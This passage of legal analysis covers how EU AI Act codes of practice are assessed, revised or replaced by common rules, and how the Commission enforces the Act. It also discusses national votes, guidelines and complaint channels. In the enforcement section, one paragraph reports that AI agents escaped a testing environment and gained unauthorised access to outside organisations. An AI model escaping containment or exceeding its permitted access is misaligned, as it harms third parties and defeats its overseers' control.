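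The outcome lets companies rely on the code regardless of where they are established or which market surveillance authority supervises them, according to a passage that Reed Smith quote. The GPAI assessment did not need to offer this benefit. National authorities enforce part of Article 50, so a company would gain little from a code that one country accepted and another rejected. Reed Smith do not report any discussion of whether particular measures were too weak.

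Even a much fuller assessment would not answer some complaints about a code's content or drafting. The Commission has to establish whether a code covers the duties in the Act, so a code can pass even if it goes beyond the Act's requirements. It can also pass if its drafters gave some participants better access than others or relied on consultants with conflicting interests. Under Article 56(4), the AI Office and the Board must aim for codes that take "due account" of everyone's interests, including those of affected people, but Article 56(6) does not make this a condition of adequacy.

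### Whether the Commission can judge part of a code

In answer to a complaint about energy consumption, the Commission said that it could judge the code only as a whole. The complaint concerned a single item in Annex XI, which lists a model's energy consumption among the things that technical documentation must contain.

The Act gives the Commission's position some support. It requires the Commission to publish an assessment of "the adequacy of the codes", which suggests one verdict for each code, and no provision mentions partial adequacy. It would also be unreasonable to reject a long code over any small flaw. Article 56(2), as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, requires the AI Office and the Board only to "aim to ensure" that codes cover the duties, and the drafters of a first code were bound to leave some gaps.

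But the Commission cannot assess a code as a whole without examining its parts. Article 56(6) requires it to assess whether a code covers "the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". These are separate obligations, so strong commitments on cybersecurity do not make up for a missing item in a model's documentation. The Commission could have dealt with the complaint about energy consumption by replying that the code does cover the item, or that the gap is too small to make the code inadequate. Nothing in the wording of Article 56(6) prevents the Commission from examining the point.

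The Commission's opinion of August 2025 shows that it can examine individual points in a code. It looked at incident reporting and cybersecurity separately and considered whether the lack of performance indicators mattered, although its conclusion concerned the whole code.

The Commission's treatment of the three chapters is even harder to reconcile with its position. It wrote in its July 2025 guidelines that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the code "in that respect". xAI can therefore rely on the safety and security chapter alone, which makes sense only if that chapter is adequate on its own.

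The copyright co-chair concludes that in practice there are three codes, although each chapter refers to "this Code of Practice" and the signature form also treats the code as one document. A critic does not need to settle the number, because if companies may rely on one chapter, the Commission should be able to say whether that chapter is adequate.

The duty to monitor provides a further argument. Under both versions of Article 56(6), the authorities must "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether a code achieves its objectives and contributes to the proper application of the Act. This duty continues after a positive assessment. If the Commission learned that signatories were fully complying with one commitment but still leaving a serious risk unaddressed, it would have to take that into account, even if the rest of the code worked well.

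The monitoring duty is a limited remedy because the Act sets no interval for monitoring and does not specify what must follow if a code is failing. According to CADE, the opinion of August 2025 leaves the Commission free to reassess the GPAI code, so a critic can ask for a new assessment. The request will be stronger if it rests on something the Commission did not know in 2025, such as evidence from enforcement or a change in what models can do. But Article 56 gives outsiders no right to a reassessment and sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

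The Commission could also find a code adequate except on one point. The Act does not expressly provide for such a finding, but Article 56(6) does not exclude it. Signatories would keep using the rest of the code and demonstrate compliance on that point by other means, much as they do when they opt out of a chapter. For a narrow gap such as energy consumption, this would be quicker than a revision and less drastic than declaring the whole code inadequate.

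### Why the Commission cannot rewrite a code itself

The Commission has the stronger argument on amendments. Article 56 gives it a limited role in writing a code. The AI Office shall "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes, and may invite providers to take part and to sign. The old power to approve a code by implementing act did not include a power to edit it. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, the Act allows it to adopt common rules, which are a separate instrument with their own procedure.

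Consent is another obstacle, because the form that companies sign commits them to the GPAI code as published on 10 July 2025. If the Commission added a stricter commitment, it could not claim that existing signatories had agreed to it. The code would also no longer be voluntary in any useful sense if the Commission could change it at will.

The Commission can still influence a text while others are writing it. The AI Office advised the chairs of the GPAI code and also commented publicly on their second draft, in an information box about "systemic risk". The Office noted there that the Act already defines the term, and suggested that the drafters' considerations might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. But according to the copyright co-chair, the chairs did not always write what the Office or the rest of the Commission wanted.

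The Commission's answer to critics is also incomplete, because it leaves out Article 56(8). This paragraph requires the AI Office, "as appropriate", to "encourage and facilitate" not only the writing of codes but also their "review and adaptation", especially when new standards emerge. Adapting a code means changing part of it and keeping the rest, so even if the Commission may be unable to make the change itself, it has the task of getting others to make it. A critic told that the Commission cannot amend a code can ask what it has done under Article 56(8).

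"As appropriate" gives the AI Office a lot of discretion. It could reasonably refuse to reopen a code that companies have only just begun to follow, or wait for a standard that is nearly finished. It would be harder for the Office to justify refusing to consider an identified conflict between the code and the Act.

### How a revision would work

The Act does not set a procedure for revising a code. It does not specify who may propose a change, who drafts it or how long the work may take. The chairs of the GPAI code attached a recommendation on regular reviews to their third draft. According to CADE, the Commission expects the AI Office to coordinate updates at least every two years, and technological developments, new risks or experience with enforcement may prompt changes. On that timetable, the first update of the GPAI code is due by the summer of 2027.

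The AI Office can begin earlier. Signatories can raise problems with it directly in the Signatory Taskforce, and Board members can do so at Board meetings. Everyone else has to write to the Office and try to persuade it. A useful proposal would identify the passage, cite the relevant duty in the Act and suggest replacement wording, since a general complaint gives officials little to propose to the drafters.

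A revision would probably resemble the original drafting, because Article 56 uses the same verbs for both. Drafting the GPAI code took almost a year from the first call for participants to publication. The AI Office opened its call for the content-labelling code on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026), and published the code about nine months later. A change to one chapter of the GPAI code could be faster, because the three chapters had separate authors.

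Few people would formally have to agree to a new version of the code. If the AI Office again appointed independent drafters, they could again overrule most of the participants. The Commission would have to hear the Board and then assess the new version before companies could safely rely on it. Neither Parliament nor the member states' governments would have a vote, and rightsholders and civil society groups could again comment but not block anything.

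In practice the companies matter most, because each decides whether to sign. They would have little reason to refuse a revision that lightened their commitments, but they might well refuse a stricter one. The Act does not specify what would then happen to the 2025 text. If the Commission let its positive assessment of that text stand, signatories could argue that they may keep following the 2025 version. To give a stricter version any force, the Commission would probably have to find that the 2025 text no longer covers the duties in the Act.

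This imbalance makes a revision risky for critics who want a stronger code, because reopening one weak passage may let companies attack others they dislike. These critics may do better to ask for a narrow adaptation tied to a specific duty than for a general review.

### What an "approved" code is now

Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which give the GPAI code its effect, still refer to "an approved code of practice", although the 2026 amendment removed the only provision in Article 56 that used the verb "approve". The European Parliament and Council amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers that do not follow an approved code or a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

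Lawyers could already read "approved" in two ways under the 2024 version. On one reading, it meant approved by implementing act. Article 56(6) used "assess" for the judgement on adequacy and "approve" only for the implementing act, and legislators normally choose different words for different things. The Commission's FAQ also linked approval by implementing act with the right to use the code to demonstrate compliance. If this reading is correct, providers could not use the GPAI code for that purpose in August 2025, because there was no implementing act approving it.

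The copyright co-chair prefers the other reading, in which "approved" means "assessed as adequate". One argument for it is that the AI Act's drafters seem to have borrowed from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also provides for codes. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority approves a code by giving an opinion on it, and the Commission decides separately whether to give the approved code general validity.

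The co-chair's second argument is that following a code has only a limited legal effect, so a published assessment should be enough to produce that effect. General validity would have had a much greater effect, which is why it required a formal act and a vote by the member states.

The Commission came to accept this reading in its guidelines of July 2025, which treated the two assessments as sufficient. It has used the word in the same way since. *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, its notice inviting companies to sign, refers to the moment when the Commission and the Board "approve the Code as adequate". A press notice is weak evidence of what a law means, but it shows how officials understand the procedure.

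Since 27 July 2026 the co-chair's reading has been clearly the better one. Recital 41 supports it, and although a recital cannot override an article, it can help explain an unclear word in one. Under the opposite reading, no code could ever be "approved", because there is no longer a procedure for approving one by implementing act. Even a company that followed every commitment would then have to demonstrate compliance by alternative means. A court would be reluctant to conclude that the legislators had made the codes useless while simplifying the rules on them.

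Replacing "approved" with "assessed as adequate" in both articles would still have been tidier. The slip is unlikely to cause a dispute, since signatories benefit from the co-chair's reading and the Commission shares it.

This reading makes a new assessment more valuable to critics. If a positive assessment makes a code "approved", a later negative one should end that status, and signatories would then have to show in some other way that they comply. Although the Commission cannot write a better code for them, it can therefore make the existing one much less useful until they accept changes.

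## Replacing a code with binding rules: conditions, votes and limits

A negative assessment would make a code less useful but would not replace it. To do that, the Commission may adopt common rules by implementing act. These would bind every company with the relevant duties, so Meta could not decline them as it declined the GPAI code. The Commission has not needed this power because it found both codes adequate. The conditions for using it differ between content labelling and general-purpose models.

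### Common rules for labelling AI-generated content

Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission may adopt common rules if it "deems the code of practice to be inadequate". The rules would specify how companies must mark AI-generated content and disclose deep fakes and certain texts. The provision sets no deadline, so the Commission could still find the code inadequate despite the positive assessment of July 2026.

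Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment casts some doubt on this. In it, the European Parliament and Council wrote that they were changing Article 50(7) "to remove the empowerments conferred on the Commission to adopt implementing acts", yet the article they adopted still contains such a power. They probably had only the approval of codes in mind, because the recital explains only why the Commission need not approve codes by implementing act. In any case, the article prevails over the recital. Companies can still cite the recital against common rules, because the legislators also wrote in it that they wanted harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary".

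Article 50(7) lets the Commission adopt common rules if a code is inadequate, but not if there is no code. This gap matters little while the 2026 code is in use. Neither article lets the Commission adopt common rules merely because too few companies have signed a code.

### Whether the power over general-purpose models has expired

The equivalent power for general-purpose models is in Article 56(9), which the 2026 amendment did not change. It lets the Commission adopt common rules on either of two conditions. The sentence opens with the words "If, by 2 August 2025", followed by the first condition, that a code cannot be ready. The second condition, which begins "or if", is that the AI Office has assessed the code under Article 56(6) and found it inadequate. The GPAI code was ready in time and received its positive assessments one day before the deadline. The Commission therefore still has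 the power only if the deadline applies to the first condition alone.

There are three arguments that the power has lapsed. First, the date comes before both conditions, so it can apply to both. Second, this reading fits the power's purpose. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and common rules were a fallback in case providers had no usable code by then and only the Act's broad wording to follow. That did not happen. Third, the legislators put no date in Article 50(7), so they knew how to create a power without one.

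On the other reading, the date limits only the first condition. A second "if" introduces the finding of inadequacy, which depends on an assessment under Article 56(6). The Commission may make that assessment at any time, and it has to keep evaluating a code after finding it adequate. A deadline makes sense for finishing a code, but much less for judging one, because a code can become inadequate as models change. If the power had expired, the Commission could find in 2028 that the GPAI code no longer covers a duty, but it could not adopt binding rules instead. Nor could it adopt them in place of later codes.

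The legislators kept Article 56(9) a year after the date, which might suggest that they thought it still had a use. This is weak evidence, because they also kept the expired deadline of 2 May 2025 for finishing the codes.

The second reading is better, mainly because the first would leave the continuing duty to evaluate codes without its most important consequence. But the wording is ambiguous enough that a provider facing expensive common rules would almost certainly argue that the Commission no longer had the power to adopt them.

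### From draft to adoption

Both articles require the examination procedure, in which national officials vote on the Commission's draft. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* sets out the steps.

The Commission first writes the draft. In a report on how the procedure was working, it promised to publish important implementing acts for four weeks of public comment before the vote (European Commission, 2016). This is outsiders' main chance to influence the text, since the Regulation gives them no part in the procedure. But the Commission decides which acts are important, and it does not publish many. It put 66 draft acts out for comment in 2020, according to a later Commission report, whereas it had adopted 1,494 implementing acts in 2016, by its own count.

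A Commission official then sends the draft to a committee with a representative from each member state, normally at least 14 days before it meets. The official chairs the meeting but has no vote. This committee is legally separate from the AI Board, so the view a government takes of the code on the Board does not bind its vote on the rules. Until the committee gives its opinion, members may suggest amendments and the chair may change the draft. The chair must look for a solution with the widest possible support and tell members how their suggestions were handled. In some cases the chair may ask for votes in writing. A government that does not reply then counts as agreeing, although any member can end the written procedure and force a meeting.

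What happens next depends on the vote:

| Result of the vote | In the committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the act | The Commission must adopt the act |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt the act, but may amend it or appeal | The Commission may not adopt the act |
| Neither ("no opinion") | The Commission may adopt the act, with some exceptions | The Commission may adopt the act |

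The exceptions give governments more control at the first stage. After "no opinion", the Commission may not adopt the act if a simple majority of the members (at least 14 of the 27) opposes it, or if the act concerns certain sensitive subjects, such as taxation or the protection of human health or safety. It also may not adopt the act if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, but the AI Act does not forbid this.

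The exception for health and safety might cover rules on systemic risk, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health and safety. It hardly covers rules on labelling deep fakes. A government that wanted to stop rules on systemic risk would have good reason to argue that "no opinion" blocks them.

The Commission could still bring an amended draft to the same committee within two months, or take the original to the appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also represents the member states and votes by the same majority, and it must give its opinion within two months. None of the exceptions for common rules applies there. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) confirms that the Commission may adopt the act if the appeal committee gives no opinion.

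The Commission has often done so. In 2018 it referred 12 draft acts on health and consumer policy to the appeal committee, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation. The committee gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11. Votes on genetically modified food and feed followed the same pattern for years. In 2017 the Commission proposed changes to deal with these deadlocks, but talks on them were still going on at the end of 2020. The 2025 document describes the same rules as before.

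Few digital measures get that far. In 2024 the committees on electronic communications, radio spectrum and electronic identification, which work with the Commission's digital department, gave ten positive opinions and no negative ones. Governments probably agree less readily than these figures suggest, since the chair can keep changing a draft until it has enough support.

### A vote in numbers

A qualified majority needs at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts that population at 452,162,974 for votes in 2026, so the supporting states need a combined population of 293,905,933. The Council updates the figures every January.

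Suppose the Commission proposes common rules for general-purpose models. Germany, France and Italy, which asked for self-regulation in 2023, vote against them, and the other 24 states vote in favour. Those 24 states meet the first condition but have only 240,389,529 people, or 53.2% of the population. The draft still receives a positive opinion, because the Treaty on European Union requires a blocking minority to include at least four states.

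If Malta, with 574,250 people, joined the opponents, the four states would have 47% of the population, well above the 158,257,042 people (just over 35%) needed for a blocking minority, and the draft would lose its qualified majority. An abstention by Malta would have the same effect, because only votes in favour count towards the majority.

But the four states have only produced "no opinion", after which the Commission may still adopt the act unless the health and safety exception applies. If it does apply, the Commission can go to the appeal committee and adopt the act after another "no opinion". To stop the rules for good, the opponents need a qualified majority of their own, which would mean persuading at least 11 more governments, representing about 82 million people.

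Small states can cause delay more easily than large ones. The 14 smallest have only 11.6% of the EU's population, but if they all voted against the draft, they would form a simple majority and block it in the first committee. The same 14 votes would not be enough to block it in the appeal committee.

Governments have strong influence over a draft implementing act while the Commission seeks their support, but a determined Commission can overrule a large minority of them and sometimes a majority. France's argument in early 2026 that only implementing acts gave member states "effective control" therefore needs qualifying.

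### What common rules may contain

An implementing act may specify what an existing duty involves, but it may not create a new one. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission receives implementing powers where a binding EU law must be implemented under uniform conditions. The Court of Justice explained the limits of these powers in 2014, in a case that Parliament brought over EURES, the EU's network of employment services. Any detail the Commission adds must respect the law's general aims and be necessary or appropriate for implementing it. The Commission may not supplement or amend the law, even on a minor point.

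Common rules could therefore specify which tests a provider must run on a model with systemic risk, and how often, because the Act already requires evaluation. They could not make providers pay rightsholders for training data, because the Act does not require it. They also could not excuse providers from a duty the Act imposes, for example by limiting systemic risk to a short list that leaves out risks to fundamental rights.

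External evaluation is a harder case. The Commission can defend this part of the GPAI code against Ebers's objection by pointing out that companies do not have to sign. If it made the same requirement binding, it would instead have to show that external evaluation is part of the duty in Article 55. Common rules might therefore have to require less than the code on some points, which should worry critics who hope that binding rules would be a stricter version of it.

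The Commission must also choose the right instrument. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the decisions setting the fees Meta and TikTok had to pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, the Commission had put its method for counting users into implementing decisions. The General Court held that the method, which it considered "essential and indispensable" for setting the fee, belonged in a delegated act, a different kind of Commission measure that can supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts.

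Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate certain items in their technical documentation, including energy consumption. If the Commission put a measurement method in common rules instead, that method could fail for the same reason as the method for counting users. People who think the GPAI code neglects energy consumption may have a better chance if they request a delegated act, because the Commission can adopt one without first finding the code inadequate. Parliament or the Council could veto it within three months.

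A company that successfully challenges common rules on such grounds might not gain much. The General Court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay, and it kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct its mistake. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could do this by adding the method to an existing delegated regulation.

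### What Parliament and the Council can object to

Neither Parliament nor the Council votes on an implementing act, although member governments vote in the committee. Under Article 11 of the European Union's 2011 Regulation, either institution may tell the Commission at any time that a draft goes beyond the powers in the underlying law. The Commission must then review the draft and explain whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it, but it does not have to change it.

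Members of Parliament cannot formally object to the rules just because they think them unwise, so they have to present their disagreement as one about the Commission's powers. They can do this for some rules that are too weak. If a draft narrowed the duty to assess systemic risks, for example, Parliament could argue that the Commission was amending the Act, which it may not do by implementing act. That argument would be much harder to make about a weak measure that stayed within what the Act allows.

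In 2018 Parliament adopted nine resolutions under Article 11, and the Council adopted none. Getting a majority for a resolution can be hard. In July 2020 an objection to a draft authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogenic chemical, failed in a 325–325 tie, according to Agence Europe's *By one vote, European Parliament refuses request to reject authorisation*.

Once the Commission has adopted an act, Parliament has a stronger remedy and can ask the Court of Justice to annul it. It challenged a Commission decision of late 2020 authorising certain uses of the same chemical, and won in April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*. The Court annulled only part of the decision and let that part stay in effect for up to another year, as the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025)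 explains. By the end of that period, the authorisation had lasted more than three years. If common rules were unlawfully weak, companies could follow them for a similar time.

### Why the Commission may leave the power unused

Nobody can require the Commission to adopt common rules. Both articles provide that it "may" do so, even after it has found a code inadequate, and a court action for failure to act can succeed only if the Commission had a duty to act.

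The Commission has several reasons to avoid replacing a code with common rules. It would first have to find fault with a code whose drafting it organised and which it has already declared adequate. Companies that had relied on the code would need other ways to demonstrate compliance, possibly for months, because the Act does not require the common rules to be ready when the negative assessment comes out. The Commission would also have to write detailed technical rules itself, after leaving that work to independent experts for the GPAI code, and return to the committee whenever the rules needed updating. The rules would also be easier to challenge in court than a voluntary code.

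The Commission also has political reasons not to use the power. The legislators amended the Act in 2026 to make it simpler to apply, and new binding rules would be hard to present as simplification. A majority of governments might support such rules, but the Commission would probably hesitate to impose them if several large member states objected, even where the procedure allowed it.

The Commission's power to impose common rules may be useful even if it is never used. The copyright co-chair thinks it gives companies a strong incentive to take part in drafting every code, because if they do not help produce an adequate one, the Commission can write rules that may be much more burdensome. The co-chair sees the timely completion of the GPAI code as evidence that the AI Act sets the right incentives.

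This is plausible, but the timing does not prove it, because the duties were about to apply and companies wanted to know how to comply with them. The threat also works better on companies as a group than on any one of them. Meta could refuse to sign and still expect the others to produce a code good enough that the Commission would not impose common rules.

The threat of common rules is probably weaker now than it was during the drafting. In early 2025 an unfinished code would have given the Commission a clear right to act. Now the Commission would have to reverse its own assessment and defend its reading of the date in Article 56(9). It would not have to defend its reading of a date for the labelling code, so the threat should be more effective when the AI Office asks companies to revise that code.

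## Leaving the code as it is: guidelines and enforcement

The Commission can weaken the effect of a bad code without reassessing, revising or replacing it. It can publish guidelines on how it interprets the duties the code covers, and it can enforce those duties against a company that has followed the code. Neither step needs the companies' consent or a vote by national officials. But the code's wording stays the same, and other companies may keep relying on the weak passage until the Commission tells them not to.

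### What guidelines can settle

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply it in practice. These are soft law. They explain how the Commission reads the Act, but a court may read it differently. Since the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, the Commission has had to involve the AI Board in writing them. Member states can also ask for an update, so a critic who fails to persuade the AI Office can ask a national ministry to request one.

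The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, eight days after the GPAI code. They cover preliminary questions, such as which models create duties for their providers. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and providers should keep documentation for downstream companies up to date throughout the model's life.

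All of this concerns who has duties and when they apply. The guidelines say little about how much a provider must do to meet those duties, which is what most critics of the code dispute.

The guidelines on Article 50 followed on 20 July 2026, almost six weeks after the content-labelling code, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The Commission had planned for them to clarify the article's scope, definitions and exceptions. Article 50 also contains duties that the code leaves out, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. In its advice to signatories, the Commission said that companies need not mark content that they generated and released before 2 August 2026.

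The Commission could also use guidelines to address the gap that Torchio and Goodger found in the copyright chapter, which on some points covers only web crawling. The guidelines could state that the duty in Article 53 extends to data from other sources. The chapter would stay as it is, but a signatory could no longer assume that following it was enough. The Commission would have to show that the wider duty is already in the Act, because guidelines cannot create one.

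### The training-data template

The Commission has already taken one subject out of the GPAI code, the level of detail in the summary of training content. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to write the summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office", and the Office used that clause to set the level of detail itself, in a template published on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the code.

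The template binds every provider, including Meta, which refused to sign the code. The Commission can change it without signatures, independent chairs or an adequacy assessment, so rightsholders could get it changed more easily than the code's copyright chapter. Under the current template, providers must give a general account of their sources, including the largest websites from which they collected data, but not the list of works that the European Writers' Council wanted.

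This method has a narrow legal basis. The Act provides for an official template for the summary, but not for a provider's copyright policy or its assessment of systemic risks. The Commission can only publish guidelines on those subjects, unless it adopts common rules.

### The powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties in Articles 53 and 55 since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The 2026 amendment did not change these powers.

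The Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. After consulting the Board, the AI Office can evaluate a provider's model under Article 92 if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

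Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with Article 53, for instance by completing its documentation. To ask for measures against a systemic risk, it must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". This requirement makes a gap in the safety and security chapter harder to correct than one in the other two chapters. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

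Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may do so if the provider has intentionally or negligently broken the Act, ignored a request to provide information or take measures, given misleading answers or refused access to a model.

Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office monitor whether providers adhere to approved codes, but breaking a commitment in a code can lead to a fine only if it also breaches the Act. The Commission takes the same position on the content-labelling code, telling companies that any enforcement would concern Article 50, not the code.

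For that code, the AI Office has separate powers, added by the legislators in July 2026, over the AI systems that it alone supervises. It can inspect and seal business premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover, for example, a chatbot that fails to mark its output, but not the duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 55.

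### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". The Office now expected providers to have signed the GPAI code or covered its three chapters in another way.

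The Commission's requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They included companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. Some may not be in breach yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

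A second round concerned two signatories of the GPAI code, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

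By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. In September a Commission spokesperson had pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, though, the known uses of the new powers are requests for information.

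These cases show that signing the code does not stop the Commission from scrutinising a company, but not yet whether it would find a company in breach for doing something the code allows. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. The Commission can cite its own guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with training, but a court need not accept them.

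The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" but is also unclear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Guidelines could settle the reporting threshold for all providers, whereas a decision against OpenAI would settle it mainly for similar cases.

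In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other groups urged the Commission to go further and fully enforce both the Act and the code, with measures up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Whether following the code protects a company

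A signatory might carry out every commitment in a chapter, and the Commission might then decide that Article 55 required more. The signatory would object that the Commission had declared the code adequate and told providers to rely on it. This objection is a serious one because EU law protects legitimate expectations.

To succeed, a company normally has to show that a competent authority gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The assurances must also have been compatible with the law, and a careful company must have been entitled to trust them. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a fine by relying on a national authority's decision, because that authority had no power to clear conduct under EU law. A model provider would have a better case because the Commission is the competent authority and gave the assurance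 itself. Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment also supports relying on that assurance.

But the company would need an unconditional promise that following the code will always mean complying with the Act, and the Commission did not give one. It said that providers could use the code to demonstrate compliance, and such evidence can be rebutted. It assessed the text of the code without examining what any particular company had done, and it left itself free to reassess the code.

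The company's argument is therefore weak against a finding that it must do more in future, but much stronger against a fine for what it has already done. Article 101 requires intention or negligence, and it would be hard to call a company negligent for following a text that the Commission had approved. If the Commission imposed a fine anyway, Article 101 would require it to take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice", but the article does not set the size of the reduction. A company that signed the code but did not carry it out could expect little benefit.

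The Commission can deal with most of the problem by giving a warning. If it first published guidelines explaining why the chapter was not enough, companies could no longer claim to be relying on its earlier view. The Commission could then ask a provider for changes and impose a fine only if the provider failed to make them. Critics of a weak code can hope that companies will behave better after the warning, but should not expect punishment for earlier conduct.

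A decision that a signatory had broken the Act despite following the code would also hurt the Commission politically. It would imply that the Commission's own assessment of the code was too generous, and it would give other companies less reason to sign. The Commission will find it easier to act against signatories that have departed from the code, and it has promised to concentrate on them.

### Where to complain about a company

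The AI Office has three channels for people who think a company has broken the Act:

| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model | Alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Complaint under Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Alleged breaches concerning AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises | No |
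| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Suspected breaches by providers of general-purpose models or certain AI systems | Yes, if they wish |

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants under Article 89(2) to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. They send a signed form by email and receive a reference number. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but according to PPC Land, the company under investigation can get access to the file. The Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file. A small company may well hesitate to complain about its main supplier under these conditions.

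The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* for Article 85 is open to far more people, but it expressly excludes complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Someone can use it to report a chatbot that does not mark its images, but not a copyright policy that falls short of Article 53.

Authors and other rightsholders therefore have no formal complaint channel for the duties that matter most to them, unless they also build AI products. They can write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative. They can also approach a national market surveillance authority, because the European Commission's *Recital 162* mentions investigations at such an authority's request.

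Insiders have a better route through the Commission's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them further questions without learning who they are.

For the two complaint channels, the Commission promises to tell complainants if their complaint falls outside its remit, but sets no deadline for deciding on the substance. A national authority can get a faster answer about AI systems because, under the amended Article 75, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act on the authority's reasoned request. Someone complaining about labelling may therefore do well to persuade a national authority to take up the case.

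All three channels concern what companies do. A complaint that the code is too weak, or that its drafting was unfair, fits none of them, because it is not an allegation that a company has broken the Act. The same grievance can fit if the complainant can point to a company whose conduct falls short of the Act even though the code permits it.

### An example: missing information about a model

Imagine a small company that sells software that summarises medical letters in Hungarian. It builds the software on a model whose provider has signed the GPAI code, and it needs to know how often the model makes mistakes in Hungarian. The provider sends the completed documentation form from the code's transparency chapter. Suppose the form does not ask for results by language, and the provider refuses the company's written request for them because it has completed the form.

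The company can use Article 89(2), but it should base its complaint on the Act, not the form. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to give downstream companies information that enables them "to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Act's list of items is only a minimum. The complaint should include the refusal and explain why the company cannot understand the model's limits without the Hungarian results.

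The provider could reasonably answer that the Commission found the code adequate for this duty, and that the results are a trade secret, which Article 53 allows it to protect. Trade secrecy might justify withholding test questions or technical details, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold an error rate.

If the Commission agrees with the company, it can request the results and ask the provider to share them. Because the provider relied on the code, a fine would be unlikely unless the provider then refused. The company might get what it needs, but the form would stay the same, so a company using another provider's model might have to make the same complaint. To have the form changed, the company would need to ask the AI Office separately, in writing, for an adaptation under Article 56(8). Its complaint would at least supply evidence that the Commission did not have when it assessed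 the code in 2025.

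## Complaining to the European Ombudsman and asking for documents

People who object to a code itself, rather than to a company's conduct, can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Parliament elects the Ombudsman, and Teresa Anjinho has held the post since February 2025. People can complain for free, without a lawyer, and even if the code does not affect them personally. But the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to do anything.

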